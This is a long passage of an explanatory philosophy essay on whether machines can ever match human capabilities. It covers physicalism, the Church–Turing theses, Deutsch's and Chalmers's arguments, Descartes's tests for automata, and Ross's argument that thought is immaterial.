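# Whether machines can match every human capability, and what physicalism says about claims that they never will

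## What it means to say that a machine will never do something

The debate about the limits of machines is over whether some human capability, such as deciding a lawsuit, proving a theorem or calming a frightened patient, will always be beyond anything that people build. Part of the debate belongs to the philosophy of mind, since a mind that is more than physical might do things that no physical device could. Part belongs to the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. Much of it is also about money and law, though the participants do not always notice this.

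Take an everyday version: "no machine will ever do a judge's job." A person who says this could mean any of the following.

1. The idea of a machine judge contradicts itself.
2. The laws of physics rule it out.
3. Physics allows it, but people could never obtain the technology.
4. People could build one, but it would always cost more than it was worth.
5. People could build and afford one, but will never choose to put it on the bench.

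Evidence that settles one of these can be worthless for another.

Some claims that a machine will never do something are true because the alternative would be a contradiction. Such contradictions follow from definitions or theorems, and experiments have no bearing on them. If "judge" means a human being who holds a certain office, then a machine will never be a judge, but we learn nothing about machines from this. The same goes for any task with a human being in its definition. A less trivial case is the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved that no digital computer can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument of this sort could prove some part of human cognition to be beyond computation, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the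 halting proof. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed. This is not a reason to think it will, and his argument does not address physical limits.

To show that physics rules out a task, someone has to derive the impossibility of that particular task from a well-tested law. For example, no signal travels faster than light, so a machine in London holding a hearing with a witness on Mars would have to wait minutes for each answer. A human judge would have to wait just as long. A law of physics that limits devices will normally limit brains too, unless brains have something that devices lack.

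Claims about obtainable technology are harder to establish. Someone would have to rule out every way of doing the task, for example by showing that the search for the right program would outlast any civilisation, or that the hardware would need more energy than people could ever gather. People usually offer a record of failed attempts instead. Such a record is good evidence of present infeasibility, which means that no one can automate the task now, although no proof or physical law forbids it. A proven limit requires a theorem, or a consequence of well-tested physical law, that rules the task out for a stated class of machines, and failed attempts are poor evidence of one.

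A claim about cost needs evidence from prices and forecasts, and a price comparison holds for roughly the year in which someone makes it. A claim about choice needs evidence about constitutions, voters, professional bodies and what societies have refused to do in the past. A country could decide that only a person may sentence another person and keep that rule for a thousand years. The claim about judges would then be true there for all that time, even if a machine drafted better judgments than any human judge.

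If a machine cannot do something then it will not, but the fact that it never does something does not show that it cannot. Turing (1950) kept these claims separate in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of 1950 would. He also forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of the right answer after five minutes. If the forecast had failed for lack of funding, that would not have been evidence against the claim that imaginable computers could do well.

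The claim that no machine will ever do something is hard to prove because it covers all future machines. One working machine would refute it, but no number of failed attempts would prove it.

### Which machine, which person, and what counts as doing the job

In the broad sense, a machine is any device that people make, and a digital computer is one kind. Turing at first wanted to allow every engineering technique, including largely experimental methods that left builders unable to explain how their own machines worked. He also wanted to exclude people born in the usual way. But a biologist might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell, which would be a great feat though hardly "constructing a thinking machine". Turing therefore allowed only digital computers.

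The broader the class of machines chosen, the more someone who says "never" has to prove. Someone who says that no digital computer will ever do a judge's job can allow that some other device might, but someone who says that no machine of any kind will do it also has to rule out robots, analogue devices and cultured nerve tissue with wires attached. The nerve tissue is an awkward case. A slab of lab-grown neurons connected to a keyboard is probably a device, while a person reared from a cell is not one in any sensible usage, and the border between them is vague.

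The human side of the comparison also has to be specified, because a system might equal the average judge, the best judge who ever sat, or a whole judiciary with its appeals courts. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Majumdar argues that "human-level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. In his notation, a system A with resource budget B gets a score Π(τ, A; B) on each task τ, and its generality is the average of those scores over tasks drawn from a particular mix, μ. Changing μ can therefore change whether the same system counts as human-level.

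Whether a machine outperforms a human can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a court hears 900 traffic cases and 100 custody cases a year. The human judge gets 5 per cent of each kind wrong, while the machine gets 1 per cent of the traffic cases and 20 per cent of the custody cases wrong. The judge makes 50 errors and the machine makes 29. If the court hears 500 of each, the judge still makes 50 errors, but the machine makes 105. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI with no stated task mix are undefined rather than false. That seems a little harsh on ordinary talk, which gets by with rough standards. But the same objection applies to people who say that machines will *never* reach human level, since they also need to say what that level is.

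A workable standard is that a machine matches people at a task if its results are at least as good as a competent person's. For a judge, the result includes the written reasons, since a ruling without good reasons is a bad ruling. The standard does not depend on whether the machine had any experience of weighing the evidence.

Some people reject this standard and hold that a machine that produces sound judgments only simulates judging. Rapaport gives the example of a program that writes music in the style of Bach. The program really does write music, whatever one thinks of the quality. Many products of mental work are like this. A valid proof, for example, is valid no matter who or what produced it. Whether the producer understands the proof is a real but separate question.

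Judging a machine by its results is also different from judging it by its resemblance to a person, and Turing's game mixes the two. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the reply is 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Slow and slightly wrong arithmetic may help a machine pass for human, but it would be a defect in a machine that adds up damages in a lawsuit. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and lose the game for that reason, but he answered that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine can in fact play well. Passing is therefore much better evidence that a machine can think than failing is that it can't.

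### Physical and non-physical minds

Several of the readings of "never" depend on what a mind is, and four terms do most of the work.

**Physicalism** is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, but two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless their dots differ. Similarly, if physicalism is true, a judge who has doubts in our world would have the same doubts in a world physically identical to ours.

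**Interactionist dualism** is the view that something non-physical in the mind changes what the body does. On this view, a judge's soul might cause a neuron to fire when it otherwise wouldn't, and as a result her hand signs an acquittal.

**Epiphenomenalism** is the view that experience is non-physical and has no effect on behaviour. On this view, when a judge feels doubt and adjourns a case, her brain causes the adjournment and the feeling of doubt plays no part in causing it.

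**Causal closure** is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. It implies that the judge's signature can be traced back through muscle, nerve and brain without invoking any cause outside physics.

Epiphenomenalists can accept causal closure, which interactionists normally deny. They agree with physicalists that physical processes cause the judgment to be written, but disagree with them about what experience is. They therefore have no obvious reason to side with interactionists about what a machine could *do*.

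That makes opinion surveys a little hard to interpret. The latest large survey of philosophers was in 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 51.9 per cent of its 1,733 respondents accepting or leaning towards physicalism about the mind, and 32.1 per cent accepting or leaning towards non-physicalism. About 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and the sample leans heavily towards the English-speaking world. "Non-physicalism" covers both interactionism and epiphenomenalism. A separate question on consciousness found 22 per cent for dualism, again without separating views on whether the non-physical part has any effects. The figures therefore do not show how many philosophers think that something non-physical moves the body.

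### Hempel's dilemma

An older difficulty with physicalism is that "physical" is hard to define. The philosopher Carl Hempel put the problem as a dilemma. If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, then physicalism is probably false, because hardly anyone thinks today's physics is complete. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, then the content of physicalism is unclear, because nobody knows what a finished physics will contain. It might even contain mental items. If physicists discovered souls that push on neurons, and wrote equations for them, the interactionist's world would count as physical.

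Some philosophers accept the first half of the dilemma and reply that today's physics is complete enough in the respects that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds some truth in this but objects that "physical" cannot just mean "in the physics we have now". Medieval physicists, for example, believed that moving bodies have a property called impetus. They were wrong, but impetus would have been a physical property, and a world that contained it could have been a physical world.

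Another proposal is that a property is physical only if it is not *fundamentally* mental. This fits the debate about minds quite well, since most physicalists mean to deny that there is a fundamental soul-force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the proposal rules out by definition a world whose fundamental properties are both mental and physical. Such a world is far-fetched, but it does not seem impossible. *Redefining Physicalism* (2018) goes further and treats physicalism not as a thesis but as a research programme that tries to explain the mental in physical terms. A programme can be fruitful, but it is not true or false, so it cannot serve as a premise in an argument about what machines can do.

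Hempel's dilemma is a real problem for anyone who wants to state physicalism exactly, but it is less of a problem for the question of whether machines can match people. The four-premise argument that they can depends on a narrower claim about the processes that produce behaviour and whether the same laws hold for things that people build. It does not require a complete inventory of the universe. Even if physicists discovered equations describing a soul, it would remain an open question whether engineers could use the newly found ingredient.

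### Turing machines and the two Church–Turing theses

Even if physical processes determine what a judge does, it does not follow without further argument that a digital computer could do the same. People often cite a famous thesis in place of that argument, but the thesis has two quite different meanings.

A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer with unlimited memory and time. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which rule to consult next, given the symbol under the head. A machine that adds one to a number written in tally marks needs only two rules. If the head is on a mark, it moves right. If it is on a blank, it writes a mark and stops. If the machine starts at the leftmost of three marks,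 it leaves four.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine can solve it. The definition sets no limit on how long the machine takes, so a computable problem may still be infeasible to solve in practice. The halting problem is the standard example of a problem that is not computable.

The model is powerful because a single machine can imitate all the others, if someone writes their rules on its tape. Turing's 1950 paper applies this idea to discrete-state machines, which jump between clearly separate states. His simple example is a wheel that clicks between three positions, while the Manchester computer of his day had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> states. One digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic machines of either size, given their tables of states. Turing cautioned that, strictly speaking, no discrete-state machines exist, because "everything really moves continuously",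 and that the description is only a convenient one for some devices. It is a further question whether the description is good enough for a brain.

The original Church–Turing thesis, from Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is about calculation by rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) formulates it as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. An effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions that a person can follow without insight or ingenuity, like a clerk who has unlimited paper and must follow a rule book exactly. Turing called such a clerk a "computer", which was a job title in 1936. The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective" is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is strong. For example, Church's definition looks quite different from Turing's but picks out exactly the same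 functions.

The physical Church–Turing thesis is the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, such as a storm, a cell or a brain, even if nothing in that system follows a set of instructions. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch formulated a version in which the universal computer is a quantum computer, which uses quantum effects to calculate.

The original Church-Turing thesis, which concerns effectively computable functions, is easily confused with claims about what physical systems can compute. Sevilla Molina and Rogstad, in *Church-Turing thesis*, begin with effectively computable functions and in the next sentence explain them as functions that can be computed "by physical means", which is already a claim about physics. Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, complain that the name now covers many theses that differ significantly from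 Church's. Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, argues that the original thesis, however well supported, does not entail that the physical world is computable, and that this remains an open question.

If judges worked from a complete rule book, the original thesis would be enough to show that a digital computer could do the job, given time and storage. But nobody has such a book, and many lawyers doubt that one could exist, so the argument has to be about the judge's brain, which the original thesis doesn't cover. That argument needs the physical thesis, or at least the weaker claim that a computer can reproduce the relevant processes as precisely as the job requires. Someone who denies even the weaker claim has a reason to doubt that a digital computer could be a judge, but not yet a reason to doubt that some other machine could, since it might use the same uncomputable physics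 as the brain.

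## If the mind is physical, can some machine do what it does?

If a judge's brain is a physical object, then at least one physical object can do a judge's job. The argument that machines can match people starts there. That leaves open whether something artificial could do the job too, whether a digital computer could, and whether anyone could find the program for it. Physicalism helps a lot to answer the first question, but much less with the other two.

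The full argument has four premises.

1. *The physical premise:* physical processes fix what people do at a task.
2. *The same-laws premise:* the laws that govern those processes hold equally for things that people build.
3. *The computability premise:* a computer can work out those processes as precisely as the task requires.
4. *The attainability premise:* people can find the right program and build the hardware to run it.

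The physical and same-laws premises together imply that some artefact could match a person. Adding the computability premise implies that a programmed digital computer could. To conclude that people can build such a computer, we also need the attainability premise.

Suppose a judge reads the papers, listens to witnesses for two days and writes a judgment. If the physical premise is true, a physical process in her brain and body leads from the light and sound that reach her to the movement of her pen. If the same-laws premise is also true, and people built a copy of her from the same kinds of matter in the same arrangement and gave it the same papers and witnesses, the copy would write a judgment just as good. The two judgments might differ, because some of the processes may be random. In that case, physical laws would determine only the odds of each ruling, and the copy would have the same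 odds as the judge.

This conclusion is weak, because an atom-for-atom duplicate of a human being is hardly a machine in the ordinary sense, and nobody knows how to assemble one. But it is enough to refute the claim that the laws of physics allow only people born in the usual way to do what a human mind does. The duplicate is also an extreme case, since much of what goes on in a body probably has no bearing on the quality of a judgment. Every part that an engineer could leave out or replace would make the result more like an ordinary machine, though physicalism alone does not determine how many such parts there are.

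Physicalists more or less have to accept the physical premise, because on their view nothing non-physical exists that could affect what the judge does. Epiphenomenalists accept it too, since they think experience has no effect on behaviour. The same-laws premise does not strictly follow from physicalism, because we can imagine a wholly physical world whose laws make an exception for manufactured things. But there is no sign that ours is such a world. Water made by burning hydrogen in a laboratory freezes at the same temperature as equally pure water from a cloud, and physicists use the same equations for an electron in a brain as for one in a machine.

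The computability and attainability premises are different, and physicalism is compatible with either one being false. A wholly physical brain could do something that no digital computer can compute. Or a computer could in principle compute everything the brain does, but the program might be so intricate that nobody ever finds it.

### Predicting a brain from its parts

Most physicalists and epiphenomenalists would probably accept a claim known as bottom-up predictability. It says that someone who knew the initial state of every lowest-level part of a physical system, and the lowest-level laws that apply to those parts, could in principle predict what the system will do, or at least how probable each outcome is. On this view, complete knowledge of the particles in a judge's body and surroundings would be enough to work out the odds that she will acquit, without any mention of justice or doubt.

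There are two main ways to deny this. One is to say that a soul intervenes, so that the particles sometimes do things nobody would expect from the physical laws alone. The other is to say that matter obeys extra laws when it forms certain wholes. The philosopher C. D. Broad discussed such laws in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* in 1925. For example, hydrogen and oxygen atoms might behave in a water molecule in ways nobody could work out from the laws that always apply to all atoms.

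Within a couple of years of Broad's writing, physicists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics, and they have confirmed its predictions for more and more molecules as computers and approximation methods have improved. Nobody has the computing power to run the same check rigorously on a whole cell, let alone a brain, so the evidence that brains are predictable from the bottom up is indirect. Molecular biology and neuroscience use bottom-up predictability as a working assumption, and it has served them well.

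Even if Broad had been right, his laws would not have given much support to the view that no machine could match a person. A special law for water molecules would apply to every water molecule, including those that chemists make. Similarly, a special law for matter organised like a human brain would presumably apply to an artificial brain with the same organisation. A brain simulation based only on the laws of particle physics would miss the effects of this extra law, but once somebody had discovered the law, they could add it to the simulation. For the law to prevent every artefact from matching a person, it would have to apply to a brain that had grown naturally but not to an identical one that had been built.

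Some physicalists call themselves "non-reductive" because they think low-level physics does not fully explain what happens at higher levels. They can normally still accept that low-level physics predicts what happens there. Hilary Putnam's example was a square peg that fits a square hole but not a round one. Someone might calculate every possible path of every particle and deduce that the peg never goes through the round hole. Putnam argued that this deduction would not explain why the peg doesn't fit, since the explanation is about the shapes. He did not deny that the deduction was possible, and an argument about what machines can do needs only the prediction.

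Bottom-up predictability establishes the computability premise only if we also assume that a computer can follow the low-level laws. The definition leaves open how the predictor gets from the laws to the prediction. If the laws involved quantities that no Turing machine can calculate, the facts about the particles would still determine the odds of an acquittal, but no digital computer could calculate those odds.

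### Physicalists who still object

If brains are physical, every argument that *no physical system* can do what a brain does must contain a mistake. We can know this before we find the mistake, just as we know that a proof that bumblebees can't fly is wrong. Building a machine that matches a person can also be no harder than building a working human brain from scratch, though that may be very hard.

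Some people who doubt that machines can match people accept that the mind is physical, so doubters need not be dualists. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend what they call a version of strict materialism and also argue that AGI is impossible. The existence of a working brain refutes neither position, because Penrose's claim is about computers and Landgrebe and Smith's is about the mathematical models that people can obtain. A reply to Penrose needs a separate argument for the computability premise, and a reply to Landgrebe and Smith needs one for the attainability premise.

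### Real proofs and simulated milk

The step from "some artefact" to "a digital computer" is complicated, because computing a process is not always the same as carrying it out. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that nobody expects to get milk from a computer simulation of lactation. Even a program that represented every cell in the udder would produce no milk. If a judgment were like milk, a perfect simulation of the judge's brain would not produce one.

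The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered this in his afterword to Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *The Turing test* (1981). Dennett asks us to imagine a computer simulation of a mathematician that works well. He argues that we would have no reason to complain of getting only representations of proofs, because a good representation of a proof is a proof. His example of a bad representation is the gibberish on a cartoon scientist's blackboard. A program that reproduced only a mathematician's verbal habits and absent-mindedness might produce similar gibberish. But if it produced the proofs a good mathematician would, other mathematicians could check them, publish them and build on them.

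Searle does not seem to disagree about the proofs. In *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1997), he granted that a simulated mathematician could do in practice what mathematicians do, though he denies that such a program would understand any mathematics.

The same reasoning covers any work whose product is abstract in Dennett's sense, like a proof or a song and unlike milk. Written judgments, translations, tax returns and history articles researched entirely in a library are all abstract in this sense. Much of this work already reaches employers and customers as a file, which is the same whether a person or a machine produced it.

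A program would need arms to do physical work such as lifting a patient out of bed. But Dennett suggests that if we think of the mind's product as something like control of the body, then that product is abstract too. A nurse's brain sends signals to muscles, and a program could send signals to motors. Building good enough arms, sensors and batteries could be a serious obstacle for some jobs, but that is an engineering problem, and a simulated brain without a body would be no less useful than a real brain without one.

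The four-premise argument does not depend on functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn. Functionalism implies that a simulation with the right internal roles really has beliefs, whatever it is made of. If functionalism is false, the simulated mathematician may believe nothing at all, but its proofs are still valid, so refuting functionalism would not refute the argument. If the computability premise is false, the argument fails even if functionalism is true, because a correct theory of what a belief is would not enable a computer to calculate something uncomputable.

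### What Turing's universal machine can mimic

The best-known support for the computability premise is Turing's work on universal machines. His example of a three-position wheel shows how one machine can imitate another. The wheel clicks to its next position every second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. Six entries in a table give the wheel's next position from each of the three positions, with the lever on and with it off. Three more entries record whether the lamp is lit in each position. A digital computer that stores these nine entries can correctly report whether the lamp is lit after any sequence of lever movements.

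With enough storage and speed, the computer can do the same for any discrete-state machine, although someone must program it afresh for each one. An interrogator who exchanged messages with the original machine and the imitation could not tell which was which. The machine's material does not matter. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, would have used wheels and cards and run about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer, but in theory the two were equivalent. Turing called it a superstition to attach much importance to the fact that nerves and modern computers both use electricity.

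Nobody has such a table for a brain, and nobody could write one out in full. A device with only 300 on-off switches has 2<sup>300</sup> states, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, a computer that mimics a large machine uses a much shorter set of rules to work out each entry as needed. Turing's argument shows that if the relevant behaviour of a brain fits such rules, a large and fast enough computer can reproduce it. The argument does not show how to find the rules, so it does not support the attainability premise.

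A brain may also not be a discrete-state machine. In a continuous system, tiny differences can grow. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If a brain is similarly sensitive, even a very good simulation of a particular judge might soon decide a case differently from the real one. This would matter a great deal for predicting her rulings, but much less for producing good ones. Similarly, a weather model stops matching the real weather after a couple of weeks, but it still produces realistic weather. So the computability premise requires only as much precision as the task does.

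### Deutsch's principle

Turing's argument applies to machines with discrete states. David Deutsch wanted a principle that would apply to everything. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate any physical system that could be realised with finite resources.

A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. If the outputs are random, they must occur with the same probabilities as in the original. A computer operates by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on the state of a finite part, and someone could write the rule for the change in a finite number of symbols.

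In pre-quantum physics, Turing machines do not satisfy this principle. A pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range. Infinitely many finite inputs could be written on a Turing machine's tape, but they can all be put in a numbered list, and mathematicians have proved that no such list can include every point in a continuous range. Most of the pendulum's positions therefore have no exact description on the tape, and the machine can only approximate them.

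Deutsch's solution was to describe a universal quantum computer. He argued that it can perfectly simulate any physical system whose quantum states form a space with a finite number of dimensions. He then gave a reason to think that real systems are like this. If the accepted theory of black holes is right, a system inside a surface of area *A* has at most

N = exp(*Ac*<sup>3</sup> / 4*ħG*)

distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *G* is the gravitational constant and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, which is big enough to hold a human brain, the exponent comes to about 1.2 × 10<sup>68</sup>. This is an absurdly large number of states, but it is finite.

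People usually apply the principle to minds by reasoning that the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws, so a universal quantum computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object, among other things, that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain.

This argument also seems to apply to ordinary digital computers. Deutsch showed that his quantum computer can calculate exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. It can do some things faster, and it can produce certain correlations between separate measurements that no classical device can reproduce, but there is no known reason why a judge would need those correlations. If speed doesn't matter, an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers can approximate the behaviour of any finite system that moves randomly between separate states, as closely as anyone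 likes.

Deutsch regarded the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy, and not as a theorem. He showed that quantum theory is compatible with it, but said that whether it holds in nature "must remain open" until physicists know more about the universe. He also saw no contradiction in a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can, which philosophers call hypercomputation. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) discusses a revised principle that allows the simulation to be approximate but requires it to be efficient. Nobody had derived this version from the laws of physics either. One reason is that physicists did not know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so they could not be sure that a computer can simulate processes such as the evaporation of a black hole.

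The principle, however, covers every finite system in the universe, while the computability premise covers only what people do at a task. If computers could not simulate an evaporating black hole, that would be no reason to doubt that they could simulate a judge, unless her brain used the same physics. Penrose suspects that brains do use physics of this kind. Most defenders of the computability premise see no evidence for that, but they have no proof of the premise either, so it remains a well-motivated assumption about how brains work.

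### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers combined several of these ideas in a short argument that there will be AI, by which he means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

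He concludes that there will be AI within centuries, unless something such as a disaster, unwillingness or active prevention stops people from using their capacities. A "machine" here is any complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way, so the word covers hearts and kidneys as well as devices. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

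The claim that the brain is a machine is close to the premise that the mind is physical, and Chalmers supports it with what biologists have found in every other organ. The claim that emulating the brain will produce artificial intelligence is nearly true by definition, because he stipulates that behaviour alone is the measure of intelligence. The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain is the most open to doubt, because it assumes both that a computer can reproduce what the brain does and that people will manage to build the emulation.

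Chalmers gives two kinds of support for that claim. One is that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and can therefore simulate any machine. This is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, and even if it is true, it doesn't provide a practical method. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that a brain has roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, which is far too many to simulate individually. A practical simulation of a judge would need a much coarser description, perhaps of neurons and their connections, that still includes everything that matters to her work. It is plausible that a coarser description would be enough, since most events in the brain involve so many molecules that no single one is likely to make a difference, but no one knows how coarse it can be.

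He also relies on the general progress of science, in which he sees no sign of a limit. People have made this kind of extrapolation about AI from the beginning. As Rapaport recounts, the researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, the field's official starting point, conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. That conjecture also depended heavily on "in principle", since a precise description might exist without anyone being able to find it.

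Chalmers also has an argument that does not depend on simulating anything. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument would apply even if the machine had to be something other than a digital computer. Its weakness, as he acknowledges, is that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. If only one planet in a billion ever gets from simple animals to something like people, we can't infer much about how hard it is from the fact that it happened here.

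The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems of mathematics, that people are more than any machine. Penrose has a related argument, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain depends on special quantum processes, engineers might build devices that use them. This reply is fair, but it supports only the weaker claim that some artefact could match a person, not the conclusion about digital computers. It also needs a new attainability premise, about devices that nobody yet knows how to design. Dreyfus's objection requires a smaller concession, because he allowed that the brain might work like a neural network, and ordinary digital computers can run neural networks.

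Searle and the philosopher Ned Block argue that an emulation might have no mind, but Chalmers sets this objection aside because he is considering only behaviour. He thinks the most important remaining objection is interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind affects the brain. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical and impossible to emulate affects what the brain does, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. He also points out that even if non-physical processes do affect behaviour, people might still be able to emulate them or create them artificially. An interactionist who claims that machines will never match every human capability therefore has to show both that non-physical processes affect behaviour and that people could never emulate or artificially create them.

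The table shows which premise each position denies. Several positions that sound like denials turn out to be compatible with all four.

| Position | Premise denied | What its holders can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionist dualism | Physical | A machine could match people if its builders could imitate or supply the non-physical part |
| Special laws for born but not built things | Same-laws | The human brain is wholly physical |
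| Broad's emergent laws | None, if the laws also apply to artificial wholes | An artificial brain with the same organisation could match a person |
| Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem | Computability, and also the physical premise if minds exceed every physical device | Computers can do any part of human work that needs no such insight |
| Penrose's non-algorithmic physics | Computability | A device that used the same physics as the brain could match a person |
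| Dreyfus's criticism of rule-following | Computability, but only for programs that manipulate symbols by rule | A system that works in another way, such as a neural network, might succeed |
| Copeland's view that the computability of nature is an open question | None, though he regards computability as unproven | Any of the three conclusions might be true |
| Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems | Attainability | The mind is physical, and a computer could follow the brain's dynamics if people had the equations and starting conditions |
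| Searle's and Block's doubts about machine minds | None | A machine could do all the work and still lack a mind |
| Epiphenomenalism | None | A machine could match people whether or not it had experiences |
| "It would cost too much" or "no one will allow it" | None | People could build the machine, but will not build it or use it |

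## The case that the mind is not wholly physical

The most direct way to resist the four-premise argument is to deny that physical processes determine what people do. On this view, a judge weighs evidence partly using something that isn't matter, and a device made only of matter would lack it. Many religious believers hold this view, but some arguments for it don't rest on faith, including the most famous one, which is about what machines can do.

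### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, René Descartes imagined automata that looked exactly like people and proposed to tell them apart from people by their speech and the range of their actions. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and might even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in the right spot. But he thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, "as even the dullest of men can do". He also thought that a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not by knowledge.

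Descartes based both predictions on the same argument. He called human reason a "universal instrument", useful in any situation, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that a machine able to cope with everything in life would need more organs than anyone could fit into it.

Cottingham's chapter in *The Cambridge Companion to Descartes* (1992) explains that Descartes accounted for digestion, memory, hunger and a sheep's flight from a wolf without appealing to a soul. He thought that people could also walk and sing mechanically, provided their minds were on something else. He invoked the soul only for what he thought mechanism could not explain. He was very confident that no machine would ever have human flexibility, but he did not claim to have proved it. He called such a machine "morally" impossible, and by moral certainty he meant certainty good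 enough to live by, about something that might still be false.

Descartes was right that nobody could build a talking machine by giving it a separate part, or a separate line in a table, for every remark it might hear. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of twenty words, and even if only a tiny fraction of them make sense, there are far too many to list. But a machine doesn't need to store every answer in advance, just as a computer doesn't need a full table of another machine's states to mimic it. Turing remarked that complaining that a machine can't have much diversity of behaviour is just complaining that it can't have much storage. Descartes also underestimated how much the brain contains. *The Immaterial Soul and the Embodied Human Being* (Cottingham, 2023) notes that he thought of nerves as little pipes filled with vapour. He knew nothing of the brain's roughly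 86 billion neurons.

The forecast did well for a long time anyway, and Carabantes López (2016) wrote that it still held after nearly four centuries. But large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text, now appear to do exactly what Descartes called "not conceivable", as Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) observe in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts them among the first artefacts to produce long, novel and apt text across a wide range of subjects. Judged by performance alone, Descartes was wrong about the speech test. The action test is still open, since no single machine yet does everything that a person does in an ordinary day, but he expected machines to fail it because of the same mistaken argument about the number of parts.

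Descartes also tried to prove, without mentioning machines, that the mind is immaterial. He could doubt that he had a body but not that he existed, so he concluded that he didn't depend on his body. Cottingham objects that someone who knows no chemistry can be sure there is a potato in front of them while doubting that there are carbohydrates, yet the potato can't exist without carbohydrates. Descartes also argued that bodies have parts and minds have none, which is hard to reconcile with the experience of wanting two incompatible things at once. Even a sound proof that the mind is immaterial wouldn't settle what machines can do.

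### Universals and the adding machine

Followers of Aristotle and of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas have an argument that applies however many parts a machine has. Anyone who understands what a triangle is understands something that holds of every triangle. But anything physical that might stand for triangles in the brain, such as a pattern of firing neurons, is a particular thing in one place. Aquinas thought that anything matter takes on becomes particular, so an intellect that grasps universal natures can't be a bodily organ in the way that the eye is.

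One reply is that the written word "triangle" is a particular patch of ink, yet it applies to all triangles. Thomists answer that ink means nothing until somebody understands it, and that the same is true of a firing neuron. This shifts the argument from what thoughts are made of to what gives them a definite meaning. Ross (1992) built the best-known modern version of the argument on this question of meaning in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*.

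Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, puts Ross's argument as a syllogism. All formal thinking, such as adding or deducing, is determinate. No physical process is determinate. So no formal thinking is a physical process. "Determinate" here means that there is a fact about which function someone is carrying out, and has nothing to do with free will or quantum chance.

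Ross borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quus". It gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise it gives 5. If a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57, its record fits quus exactly as well as it fits addition. Testing it on bigger numbers doesn't settle which operation it performs, because we can always define another quus that diverges later. Ross offered one that matches addition for the first 10<sup>40</sup> years and then gives answers too large by one. Ross argued that describing the calculator's innermost workings doesn't settle it either, because any physical process, however fully described, fits incompatible functions equally well. He concluded that nothing physical makes it true that the calculator adds.

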